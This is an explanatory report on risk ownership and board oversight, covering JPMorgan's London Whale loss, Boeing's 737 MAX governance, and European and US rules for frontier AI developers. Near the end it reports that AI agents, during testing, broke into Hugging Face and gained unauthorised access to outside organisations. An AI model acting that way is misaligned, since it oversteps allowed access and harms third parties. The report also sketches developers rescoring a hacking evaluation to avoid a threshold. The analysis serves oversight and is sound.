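Each breach produced a notice to managers and risk staff. Someone was then supposed to reduce CIO's position or justify keeping it. The subcommittee found that managers mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. No breach led to a thorough review of the portfolio.

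One limit capped how much the value of CIO's portfolio could change if credit spreads moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. Credit spreads are the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a risky company. CIO exceeded this limit in January and was more than 1,000% over it by mid-April. Risk staff said that the measure was out of date and that they were developing better ones. They may have been right about the measure, but they let the position grow while they worked on a replacement.

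Another measure, which regulators required, estimated how much CIO might lose in a very bad year. Early in 2012 it produced a figure of about $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, CIO's head of market risk, wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The eventual loss was close to the estimate, though this was partly coincidence because the measure described an extreme year and did not forecast what would happen. Still, a result several times higher than expected gave a risk officer good reason to find out whether the model or the portfolio had changed.

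The limits were also too broad. They applied to CIO as a whole, and the task force found none that specifically capped the size of the credit portfolio. A risk officer who wanted to stop the traders therefore could not point to a maximum position and had to argue from general measures, which the traders could dispute.

### How a new model halved the reported risk

JPMorgan used value at risk (VaR) to estimate the most a portfolio should lose in a day, except on about one trading day in 20. The VaR limit was $95 million for the Chief Investment Office (CIO) and $125 million for the whole bank. In mid-January 2012, CIO's VaR exceeded its limit and pushed the bank's total over the bank-wide limit.

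Dimon and John Hogan, who had just become chief risk officer, agreed to raise the bank's limit temporarily to $140 million. The email asking for the increase said a new VaR model was nearly ready and would cut CIO's figure by 44%, to $57 million. Dimon replied, "I approve." Everybody involved could therefore see that the breach would end without CIO selling any of the risky positions.

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in CIO's London office, built the model. He had never developed a VaR model before, and he did not get the extra help he asked for. At the time, he reported to one of the traders responsible for the portfolio, and that trader had told him to build the model that would measure its risk.

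They also pressed the bank's Model Review Group, which had to check the model, to work faster. The group was outside CIO, so it should have been a real obstacle. The task force describes this pressure and quotes an email about the need to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR" (QR was the bank's quantitative research team). The group approved the model at the end of January. It had noticed some weaknesses and asked CIO to fix them, but did not make sure that CIO had done so.

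Staff ran the model by copying and pasting figures between Excel spreadsheets, and one formula was wrong. It should have divided each change in a price measure by the average of the old and new values. Instead, it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so each calculated change was half what it should have been. For example, if the measure rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%.

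The task force concluded that the mistake had probably lowered VaR, but did not say that it explained the whole fall. In April the bank reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for CIO. On 10 May it abandoned the new model and recalculated the figure with the old one, which gave $129 million.

### Lowering the reading without lowering the risk

CIO was well below its $95 million limit under the new model, which gave an average of $67 million, but well above it under the old model, which gave $129 million. If the new model consistently gave about 52% of the old model's reading, the $95 million limit now allowed positions that the old model would have put at about $183 million (95 × 129/67). The model change had much the same effect as nearly doubling the limit, but nobody had to ask the directors or the chief risk officer for a higher limit.

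An owner who controls how risk is measured can thus bring reported risk under the limit without reducing the risk. This need not involve fraud. CIO's staff had a reasonable case that the old model was too cautious, and banks have to improve their models from time to time. But people examine unwelcome results more carefully. The spreadsheet error halved CIO's VaR, which looked like the improvement the traders had been expecting, whereas they would have looked for an error immediately if the figure had doubled. NASA's engineers were similarly selective when they found reasons to discount both formulas that predicted serious damage to Columbia.

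The traders also had some control over how the portfolio was valued. Dealers quote one price for buying a derivative and another for selling it, and CIO had normally valued its positions near the midpoint. From late January, it increasingly used whichever end of the range made its losses look smaller. By mid-March, the difference from midpoint values had reached $432 million, according to one trader's spreadsheet. The finance staff who checked the values generally accepted prices within the quoted range. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million because it had lost confidence that the traders had valued the portfolio in good faith.

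An AI developer could make the same mistake with a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose its policy requires stronger security once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model solves 32 out of 50, or 64%. The builders then review the tasks and discard ten as flawed. The model had solved nine of those, so its score falls to 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, and the requirement no longer applies. All ten tasks may have been flawed, but the builders had no reason to look equally hard at the 18 tasks the model failed, some of which may have been impossible to solve because they were broken.

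A company can make it harder to get around a risk limit by changing how risk is measured. It can set the test for a new model before anyone sees the results, run the old and new models side by side for a while, and require whoever set the limit to set it again whenever the measure changes. At JPMorgan, that last requirement would have forced somebody to say openly that CIO should be allowed almost twice as much risk. Independent review was not enough, since the Model Review Group was independent of CIO and still approved the model. The group also needed enough time to test the spreadsheets and the authority to keep the old model in use until it had finished.

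### What the directors heard

Notices of the January breach reached Dimon, but the directors did not get a clear warning about the portfolio. CFO reported that the task force found CIO had failed to escalate the problem to senior management and the board. A committee of directors that reviewed the loss also complained that the problem had not been escalated to the board's risk committee, which oversaw the bank's risk policies. The risk committee could hardly question the strategy because nobody had explained its dangers to them.

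By early April, newspapers had reported on the trades. On a call with investors on 13 April, Dimon dismissed the coverage as "a complete tempest in a teapot". Four weeks later, the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the quarter. In the accompanying quarterly report, management said that its disclosure controls, the procedures meant to get important information to investors, were effective.

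The SEC, the US securities regulator, brought a case against the bank over this in 2013. By the time of the May report, senior managers had learned of serious weaknesses in how CIO checked its valuations but had not properly informed the board's audit committee, which oversaw the bank's financial reporting. The directors therefore lacked important information, first about the size of the danger and later about the controls that should have revealed it.

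At the end of March, internal audit rated CIO's controls over market risk and valuation as needing improvement, but by then the portfolio had tripled in size.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal supervisor, received notices of CIO's breaches but did not pursue them at the time. The bank also failed to get the OCC's approval for the new model. Arndorfer and Minto's proposal to treat supervisors as a fourth line of defence would have added little unless the OCC had also read the bank's reports more critically.

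### Penalties and repairs

On 14 January 2013, JPMorgan Chase received its first sanctions, accepting orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC to correct its controls. The bank told investors that its own reviews had recommended many of the required actions and that it had already begun some of them. In September it agreed to pay about $920 million to the SEC, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and Britain's FCA. The following month it paid another $100 million to the American derivatives regulator.

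Together these penalties came to about a sixth of the trading loss. Most of the damage had fallen on the bank itself, which makes the failure more worrying for anyone who hopes to control AI developers through liability. With billions of dollars of the bank's own money at stake, its owners already had a strong reason to want the position stopped, but CIO's risk officers still lacked the means to stop it.

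After the loss, JPMorgan replaced the leaders of its Chief Investment Office and hired more risk staff. It set limits specific to the credit portfolio, and the unit's risk committee began to meet weekly with people from other parts of the bank. JPMorgan's later annual reports describe a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and is accountable to the board, mainly through its risk committee. This gives the chief risk officer access to the directors, but it helps more junior risk officers only if the chief risk officer, rather than the head of a trading unit, decides their pay and promotion.

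### Were the people to blame?

The bank itself put more weight on individual conduct. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors, called CIO's judgement, execution and escalation poor. The bank also conceded that scrutiny had not kept up as the portfolio became more complex. It recovered pay from several of those responsible, and Drew gave up about two years' pay. Prosecutors charged two former CIO employees in 2013 with hiding losses.

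There is a fair argument that individuals were more to blame for the loss than the bank's risk structure. JPMorgan's other trading businesses came under the same chief risk officer and board, and none of them lost $6 billion that year. If the structure was at fault, it is odd that it failed so badly in only one place. Better people in the Chief Investment Office might have sold the position in January, and a more stubborn risk officer might have refused to allow the breaches of risk limits.

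Dimon accepted some blame too. A company statement reproduced by ABF Journal (2013) said he bore "ultimate responsibility" for the failures. The task force said that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", and the board halved his pay for 2012. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, thought the task force's report treated him too gently. The report described its view of Dimon as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, was a senior executive of the bank, so the task force's judgement of the chief executive was not independent assurance.

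Prosecutors dropped the charges against individuals in 2017, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony. By then, Iksil had publicly claimed that senior managers had approved and monitored the strategy he carried out. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the breach notices support at least the claim that managers could see much of what was going on.

Individual conduct may account for the favourable valuations, but it poorly explains more than 330 breaches, because so many people in different jobs saw the notices and let them pass. CIO also differed somewhat from the bank's other businesses. The task force itself reported that CIO had received less scrutiny than the investment bank and had less detailed risk limits. The two divisions had similar roles on the organisation chart, but the people in those roles had less power over the traders in CIO.

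## What Boeing's board was told about the 737 MAX

JPMorgan's board had a risk committee that nobody clearly warned, but Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, according to the shareholders who later sued its directors. Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed within five months, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused new flight software, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

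### Certifiers on Boeing's payroll

An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified that its design meets safety rules. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so it authorises manufacturers to do much of the checking under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Employees in Boeing's ODA unit review designs and test results and sign approvals on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises the unit and makes some decisions itself.

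Suppose a member of the unit is reviewing the analysis of a new sensor and thinks it needs another test, which would take a month. The FAA appointed her, and she is supposed to decide as it would. But she still reports to Boeing, which pays her salary, and a manager with a delivery date to meet may influence her next raise.

The case for delegation resembles the case for making builders own risks, since Boeing's engineers knew the 737 better than anyone at the FAA. Delegation also has a similar drawback, because the FAA relies partly on the company's description of a design when it decides what to delegate. It may hand over a review it should have done itself if that description makes a dangerous system look minor.

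The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors the report identified, including production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation", the divided loyalty of employees who represent the FAA while working for Boeing. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the investigators found that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA and hid the existence of MCAS from pilots.

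The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", but a criminal case also supports the claim that the FAA did not get the information it needed. In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge related to the FAA's evaluation of the MAX. It agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, and to strengthen its controls against fraud. The case is weaker evidence against delegation itself, because the charge concerned Boeing pilots who dealt with the FAA about training rather than the ODA unit.

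### When directors are liable for not knowing

Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties. Shareholders can sue directors there on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people its product injured.

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had pleaded guilty to a crime over payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. But he would hold them liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

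Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this test in 2006. Directors fail it if they never set up any system for reporting or control, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. The distinction matters because Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, and the courts treat bad faith as disloyalty.

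For years, shareholders rarely succeeded with such claims, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* made the first kind more credible. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products that caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) reports that many consumers fell ill and three died. The lower court dismissed the suit because it thought the shareholders were alleging that Blue Bell's reporting system worked badly, not that the board had none.

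The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the court observed that the directors had no food safety committee, no regular process for management to tell them about food safety risks, and no schedule for discussing those risks. Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food rules, but the court did not accept this as evidence that the board itself was monitoring safety. Strine (2019) wrote for the court in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that directors must make a good-faith effort to exercise care, and that failing to make that effort is disloyal.

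Boeing's shareholders made a similar complaint. They alleged that no committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee, which oversaw risk, concentrated on financial matters. They said safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and that management had no set procedure for reporting on it and sent only occasional, mostly favourable reports. Employees' safety complaints might reach managers, but according to the complaint, managers had no process for passing them on to the directors. The shareholders also argued that the Lion Air crash was a red flag and that the board treated it mainly as a problem for Boeing's reputation.

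The directors asked the court to dismiss the case. A board normally controls its company's lawsuits, including any against its own members. To bypass the board, shareholders must describe specific facts suggesting that the directors cannot decide impartially whether to sue, for instance because most of them face a substantial likelihood of liability. In September 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn ruled that the Boeing shareholders had met this requirement. She let the oversight claims against the directors proceed but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*).

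She was ruling on whether the allegations, if true, would make a case. At that stage, a judge must draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors stressed that the court had only a "partial record" and said they remained confident about what the full record would show. They signed a settlement two months later, so the case never went to trial, which could have established what they knew.

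The law firm Weil (2021) concluded from the ruling that boards should oversee "mission critical" safety risks and document their work in a form that shareholders can inspect. This advice is sensible because shareholders can demand a company's internal records before they sue, and a judge may infer from minutes that never mention safety that nobody discussed it. But it also gives directors a reason to care about how their oversight appears in those records.

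### How bad news gets lost

The Boeing complaint alleged that managers knew things the directors did not. This can happen even if every manager usually reports bad news. Suppose an engineer's warning must pass through four layers of management to reach the board, and each layer passes it on with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The board hears the warning with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For the board to hear 90% of warnings, each layer would have to pass on more than 97%.

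A board can also have a direct channel, such as a safety officer who reports to a board committee. If this channel carries half of all warnings, independently of the managers, the board misses a warning only when both routes fail. The chance of that is 0.59 × 0.5, or about 30%, so the board hears about 70% of warnings.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because managers in the same company often dislike the same kinds of news. Suppose half of the warnings concern problems that are easy to fix, and managers always pass these on. The other half threaten the schedule, and each layer passes them on with probability 0.6. The average for each layer is still 0.8. The board now hears about 56% of all warnings, which looks like an improvement, but only 13% of those that threaten the schedule (0.6 to the fourth power). The direct channel raises that 13% to about 56%, provided the safety officer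 does not share the managers' reluctance.

### The board that heard a great deal

The settlement of the first suit required a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing and changes to its governance. Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, her ruling in a later suit, lists the main ones:

- an Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, independent of management, which Boeing had already set up in August 2019
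- a safety organisation that reports to Boeing's chief engineer and to that committee
- regular safety reports to the board and the committee
- at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety
- different people as chief executive and chair of the board.

The safety organisation's second reporting line is the kind of direct channel that the calculation supports. It also takes safety specialists' reports to the chief engineer, who does not run a production line. But these terms mainly concern who receives information. They do not include the power to refuse a waiver regardless of what the programme manager wants, which the US Navy gives its technical authority.

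After the reforms, directors discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Management had to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable. The committee received a register of safety risks, reports on incidents in service and updates on the system employees used to raise concerns.

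On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew off a nearly new 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The aircraft landed safely, with eight people slightly injured. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier, had delivered the aircraft's body with defective rivets. Boeing staff had removed four bolts and opened the door plug to replace the rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back. They had not recorded the removal or carried out a quality inspection. A special FAA audit later identified 97 alleged breaches of FAA requirements at Boeing and Spirit.

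The directors had heard about many of the related problems. They knew that Boeing had lost experienced workers during the pandemic and that Spirit was delivering defective parts. The reports they received also covered wrongly "stamped" work, where employees certify a step or an inspection that they have not done properly. In 2022, management described new training and analysis of the causes. In 2023, it reported that the rate of wrongly stamped work had been "steady" since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet led to a meaningful improvement.

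The directors received less specific information about removal records. Annual compliance reports mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew what these were about. Directors can therefore receive many reports and still lack the detail they need. The reports also tended to present each problem alongside management's remedy, which made the problem look under control. A director could have asked for evidence from someone outside the factory that the new training was working.

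The production schedule raised the same difficulty, because the managers who wanted to reach the target rate were also judging whether it was safe to try. In December 2022, management rated staffing, quality, the supply chain and the health of the factories yellow or red. It had delayed its target of 38 MAXs a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023, so the warnings did have some effect. In April 2023, with several risks still rated yellow, management told directors that the planned rate was "proceeding with manageable risk". After the accident, the FAA capped production at 38 a month.

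Similar doubts remained about delegated certification. In 2022 the safety committee saw the results of a survey of ODA unit members, and the next year's compliance report still listed interference with them as a risk. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered the FAA to convene found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still affect members' pay and furlough ranking. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees viewed Boeing's safety culture differently.

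The door plug accident suggests that Boeing changed what its directors heard faster than it changed how people worked on the factory floor. But one accident cannot show that the reforms failed, since nobody knows how many others they prevented. The door plug also had a manufacturing fault, whereas MCAS had a design flaw. The committee responded quickly, meeting within a day and planning a factory inspection that took place on 18 January.

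### Why the second suit failed

Shareholders sued again after the door-plug accident, arguing that directors had ignored dozens of red flags. Their complaint devoted 95 pages to reports the board had received over three years. Zurn dismissed it on 13 August 2026, again without a trial. She found "yellow flags" about general risks, often with a description of management's response. She found no sign that the directors had acted in bad faith.

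The judge did not count reports of debris left in aircraft, poor control of tools or pressure on ODA members against the directors, because the shareholders had not linked these problems to the door plug. She also distinguished business risk from legal risk. Directors have wide discretion over business risk, which here included inexperienced workers and production targets, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law.

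A good argument for this leniency is that directors would have a reason to ask for fewer worrying reports if every one made them easier to sue. Judges also know how events turned out, so they can easily overestimate how clear a warning was at the time. Zurn was concerned that the volume of Boeing's reporting, which was good practice, would be treated as evidence of disloyalty.

The duty does little to make oversight effective. The first group of Boeing shareholders got past dismissal by alleging that the board had hardly any system for overseeing safety. The second group lost because the board had an elaborate system, and the court did not have to decide whether it worked well. At the time of the ruling, a separate federal suit about what Boeing had told investors was still pending.

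### What the duty asks of an AI developer's directors

The first requirement for directors of a frontier AI developer incorporated in Delaware is fairly clearly to make a good-faith effort to set up their own system for overseeing severe risks from its models. They could give a committee responsibility for those risks, discuss them on a fixed schedule, and require management to report dangerous test results and serious incidents. A published safety framework would not be enough if nobody told the board whether staff were following it, just as Blue Bell's directors could not rely on the company's compliance with food rules.

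Once such a system exists, directors have to do much less to meet the duty. Suppose the directors of the invented company, which is finishing a model with strong hacking skills, hear that there is a 2% chance of a serious accident. They discuss it, ask for more safeguards and approve the release anyway. If the release breaks no law, a Delaware court would probably treat the approval as a business decision, even if most of the possible harm would fall on outsiders.

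Theft of the model's weights might also count as a business risk. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to reach its customers. He reasoned that how much effort to spend on preventing crimes by third parties is a business decision unless a law or regulation requires otherwise. He could imagine an extreme case in which directors would be liable for ignoring a business risk, but no Delaware court had yet held directors liable for that.

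A 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, so a risk owner or chief risk officer who knowingly ignored clear warnings in their own area could also be liable. The board would normally decide whether the company should sue them. In the second Boeing case, the claims against 13 officers failed because the judge found that the directors could make that decision impartially.

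OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose charters name a public purpose. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. They can therefore delay a release to protect outsiders even if shareholders lose money, which directors of an ordinary company may not be free to do.

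But the people they protect cannot enforce that balance in court. Only shareholders can, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them, or a smaller stake if the company is listed on a stock exchange. Even then, the law accepts a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. An investor with a 2% stake in a frontier developer may have more to gain from an early release than from suing to delay it.

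Legislation could make the duty stricter by turning some business risks into legal ones. Suppose a law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, and the chief risk officer tells the board that testers skipped a mandatory evaluation. The directors would then know of a probable breach of the law. If they knowingly let it continue, they could not defend themselves by saying they had weighed the risk and made a business decision.

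## Roles required by the European code and American laws

Delaware law leaves directors largely free to choose how they oversee a dangerous product, as long as they try in good faith. In July 2025, the European Union (EU) published a more detailed code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Commitment 8 of the code describes who in a company should own the severe risks from its models, who should monitor those risk owners, and who should give the board assurance. American rules mostly leave those choices to the companies.

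### The four roles in Commitment 8

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities. EU law presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the text, the drafters said they expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

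Commitment 8 requires a company to define four responsibilities clearly and divide them among the levels of its organisation in a way that suits its structure. It then describes one detailed arrangement, and a company that adopts it is presumed to have done enough. Any other company has to defend its own design. The job titles and the limits on combining roles are part of that arrangement, so they are closer to a safe harbour than to a strict rule.

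Commitment 8 assigns oversight of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk to a specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Boeing's shareholders complained that its board had no committee of this kind for aircraft safety. Commitment 8 does not specify how often the committee meets, whether executives may sit on it, or whether it can stop a release.

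The code assigns ownership of risks to senior executives who also run the work that creates them, such as the head of research or the head of product. These executives manage the risks and the company's response to serious incidents, and they delegate narrower responsibilities to the managers of particular research fields or products. This makes builders the owners of risk, for much the same reasons that Arndorfer and Minto gave for banks. In the invented company that is finishing a model with strong hacking skills, the chief scientific officer would qualify as the owner, but a compliance director with no control over the model would not.

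At least one other senior executive supports and monitors this work. The code's examples are a chief risk officer and a vice president for the safety framework. This executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. This is the only express ban on combining roles in Commitment 8, and it covers the executive's own job but not whom the executive reports to. A company could still claim to comply with the ban if its chief scientific officer set the chief risk officer's bonus.

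The monitoring role also includes conducting risk assessments. Schuett left risk estimation to the people who build the models, so the code could give directors a second estimate. But the risk owner is also responsible for managing the assessment process, and the code does not specify how to divide the work. If the chief risk officer's staff only read the owner's results and write them up, rather than running their own tests, directors will not get a second estimate.

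Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance by telling the board or another independent body whether the company's risk processes are adequate. An internal audit function or its equivalent supports this person, along with outside assurance "as appropriate". Commitment 8 does not expressly bar this person from research or product work, although nobody could credibly audit a model they had helped to build.

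Smaller companies may give oversight to a single director and monitoring to a single executive, and nothing expressly bars that executive from also running research. The board can provide the assurance itself by periodically reviewing the company's processes. A start-up therefore doesn't need to hire an audit department, but it may also adopt the arrangement that failed at NASA, where the people who ran the shuttle programme also judged its safety.

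### Resources, culture and records

Commitment 8 also requires directors and executives to make sure that people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Governance rules rarely mention computing power, but including it is valuable because a risk officer who lacks the computing power to repeat a test has to trust the result from the team that built the model.

Suppose the invented company's model can break into a well-protected system, but succeeds in only 1% of attempts. If the chief risk officer has the budget for 20 attempts, the chance of seeing no success is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. The same officer, equally independent in both cases, would probably miss the danger on the smaller budget and find it on the larger one. The code sets no minimum budget, so a regulator would have to judge whether 20 attempts were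 enough.

The code requires companies to promote a "reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk among the people responsible for it. It gives examples of a healthy culture, none of which is compulsory: staff can challenge decisions, pay does not reward excessive risk-taking, managers act on concerns and do not retaliate against people who take them to the authorities, and staff report in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns.

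Other parts of the chapter require companies to document how the roles work. A company's safety framework must describe who is responsible for what, and the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For each model, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must check whether it has followed its framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

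These records would help an investigator establish what the owner knew, but Commitment 8 gives none of the four roles a veto. If a company finds the risks unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the risks again. Commitment 8 does not specify who decides whether the risks are acceptable. A company could let the head of research decide, even over the chief risk officer's recorded objection.

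### A voluntary code beside a binding law

The code is voluntary and offers developers one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to the code's introduction, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article does not mention board committees or chief risk officers.

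According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that signs the code can expect enforcement to focus on whether it follows it. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, such as by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Commitment 8 therefore affects even companies that reject it, because they may have to explain what they do instead. The lack of a risk committee would count as evidence that a company manages risk badly, but would probably not be an offence in itself.

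The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the listed companies, such as IBM and Aleph Alpha, may never train a model to which Commitment 8 applies. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

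Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). This complaint has some basis, since Commitment 8 describes an organisational structure that Article 55 doesn't mention. But a duty to reduce risks is hard to meet if nobody in the company is responsible for it, and Meta remains free to propose a different structure.

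### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that amendments that summer delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not the power to fine model developers.

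So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. A company can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

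Two incidents that summer made the questions more urgent. During tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests.

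Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer could be legally exposed well before its board has considered a release. The code is broader than the Act here, since its signatories agree to manage risk throughout development.

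In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In those cases, staff cannot give directors the information they need for oversight.

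She also said that the Commission usually starts by requesting information and could open investigations later. The topics it has named publicly do not include risk ownership or board committees, so Commitment 8 remains largely untested. Enforcement may also be slow. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* reports that proceedings usually take months or years, and that the Commission was not discussing bans. One EU official said that Europe's dependence on the United States influenced enforcement, and the AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit said the responsible unit needed many more people and more technical expertise.

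### American rules leave most roles open

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the internal governance practices for implementing it. The law does not specify who must hold which responsibilities, so a framework that made the chief executive responsible for everything might satisfy it.

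SB 53 also requires these developers to follow the framework they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A law like this can turn a business risk into a legal one for directors of Delaware corporations.

This gives a company a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer's framework requires the chief risk officer's approval for every release, while another's requires only that "senior leadership" consider the risks. If each releases a model over its chief risk officer's objection, only the first has broken the law, although both did the same thing. A company cannot escape a prescribed role by writing a vaguer policy.

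SB 53 is more specific than Commitment 8 about how warnings from employees reach directors. Large developers must let employees who work on severe risks report dangers or breaches of the law anonymously, and must give them monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This gives directors a direct way to receive warnings that layers of management might otherwise filter out.

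The channel protects staff who assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, but it may not protect an engineer in another team who notices something alarming. Directors receive updates quarterly, so a report made just after one update could take nearly three months to reach them. At a company that releases models often, the model could already be in use by then.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's SB 53, with published frameworks and a state office to supervise developers. The final law lets each company choose its own risk owner and lacks California's rule about sending staff reports to directors. Developers must generally report serious incidents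 within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline is easier to meet if a company has already decided who will investigate and who will call the regulator.

Illinois's SB 315 emphasizes assurance more, requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor can discover that a documented safeguard isn't in use, but a developer may release several models between audits. The audit's usefulness to the board also depends on whether directors see the auditor's findings directly or get a summary from the managers whose work was audited.

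Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 covered outside certifiers and auditors of AI, but neither specified who inside a developer should own a risk. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury or damage. This could reward developers for accepting outside scrutiny, but certifiers that compete for their business have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 addressed part of that problem by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and limiting their ties to the companies they audit.

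On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. Meta had earlier refused to sign the European code, which also recommends a board committee. The accord, however, is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still have an indirect effect, because directors would find it harder to claim later that they did not know about a problem if a board committee had received clear warnings.

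In the table, "open" means that the company chooses. A dash marks a role that the provisions described here do not cover.

| Instrument | Board oversight | Risk ownership | Monitoring and challenge | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
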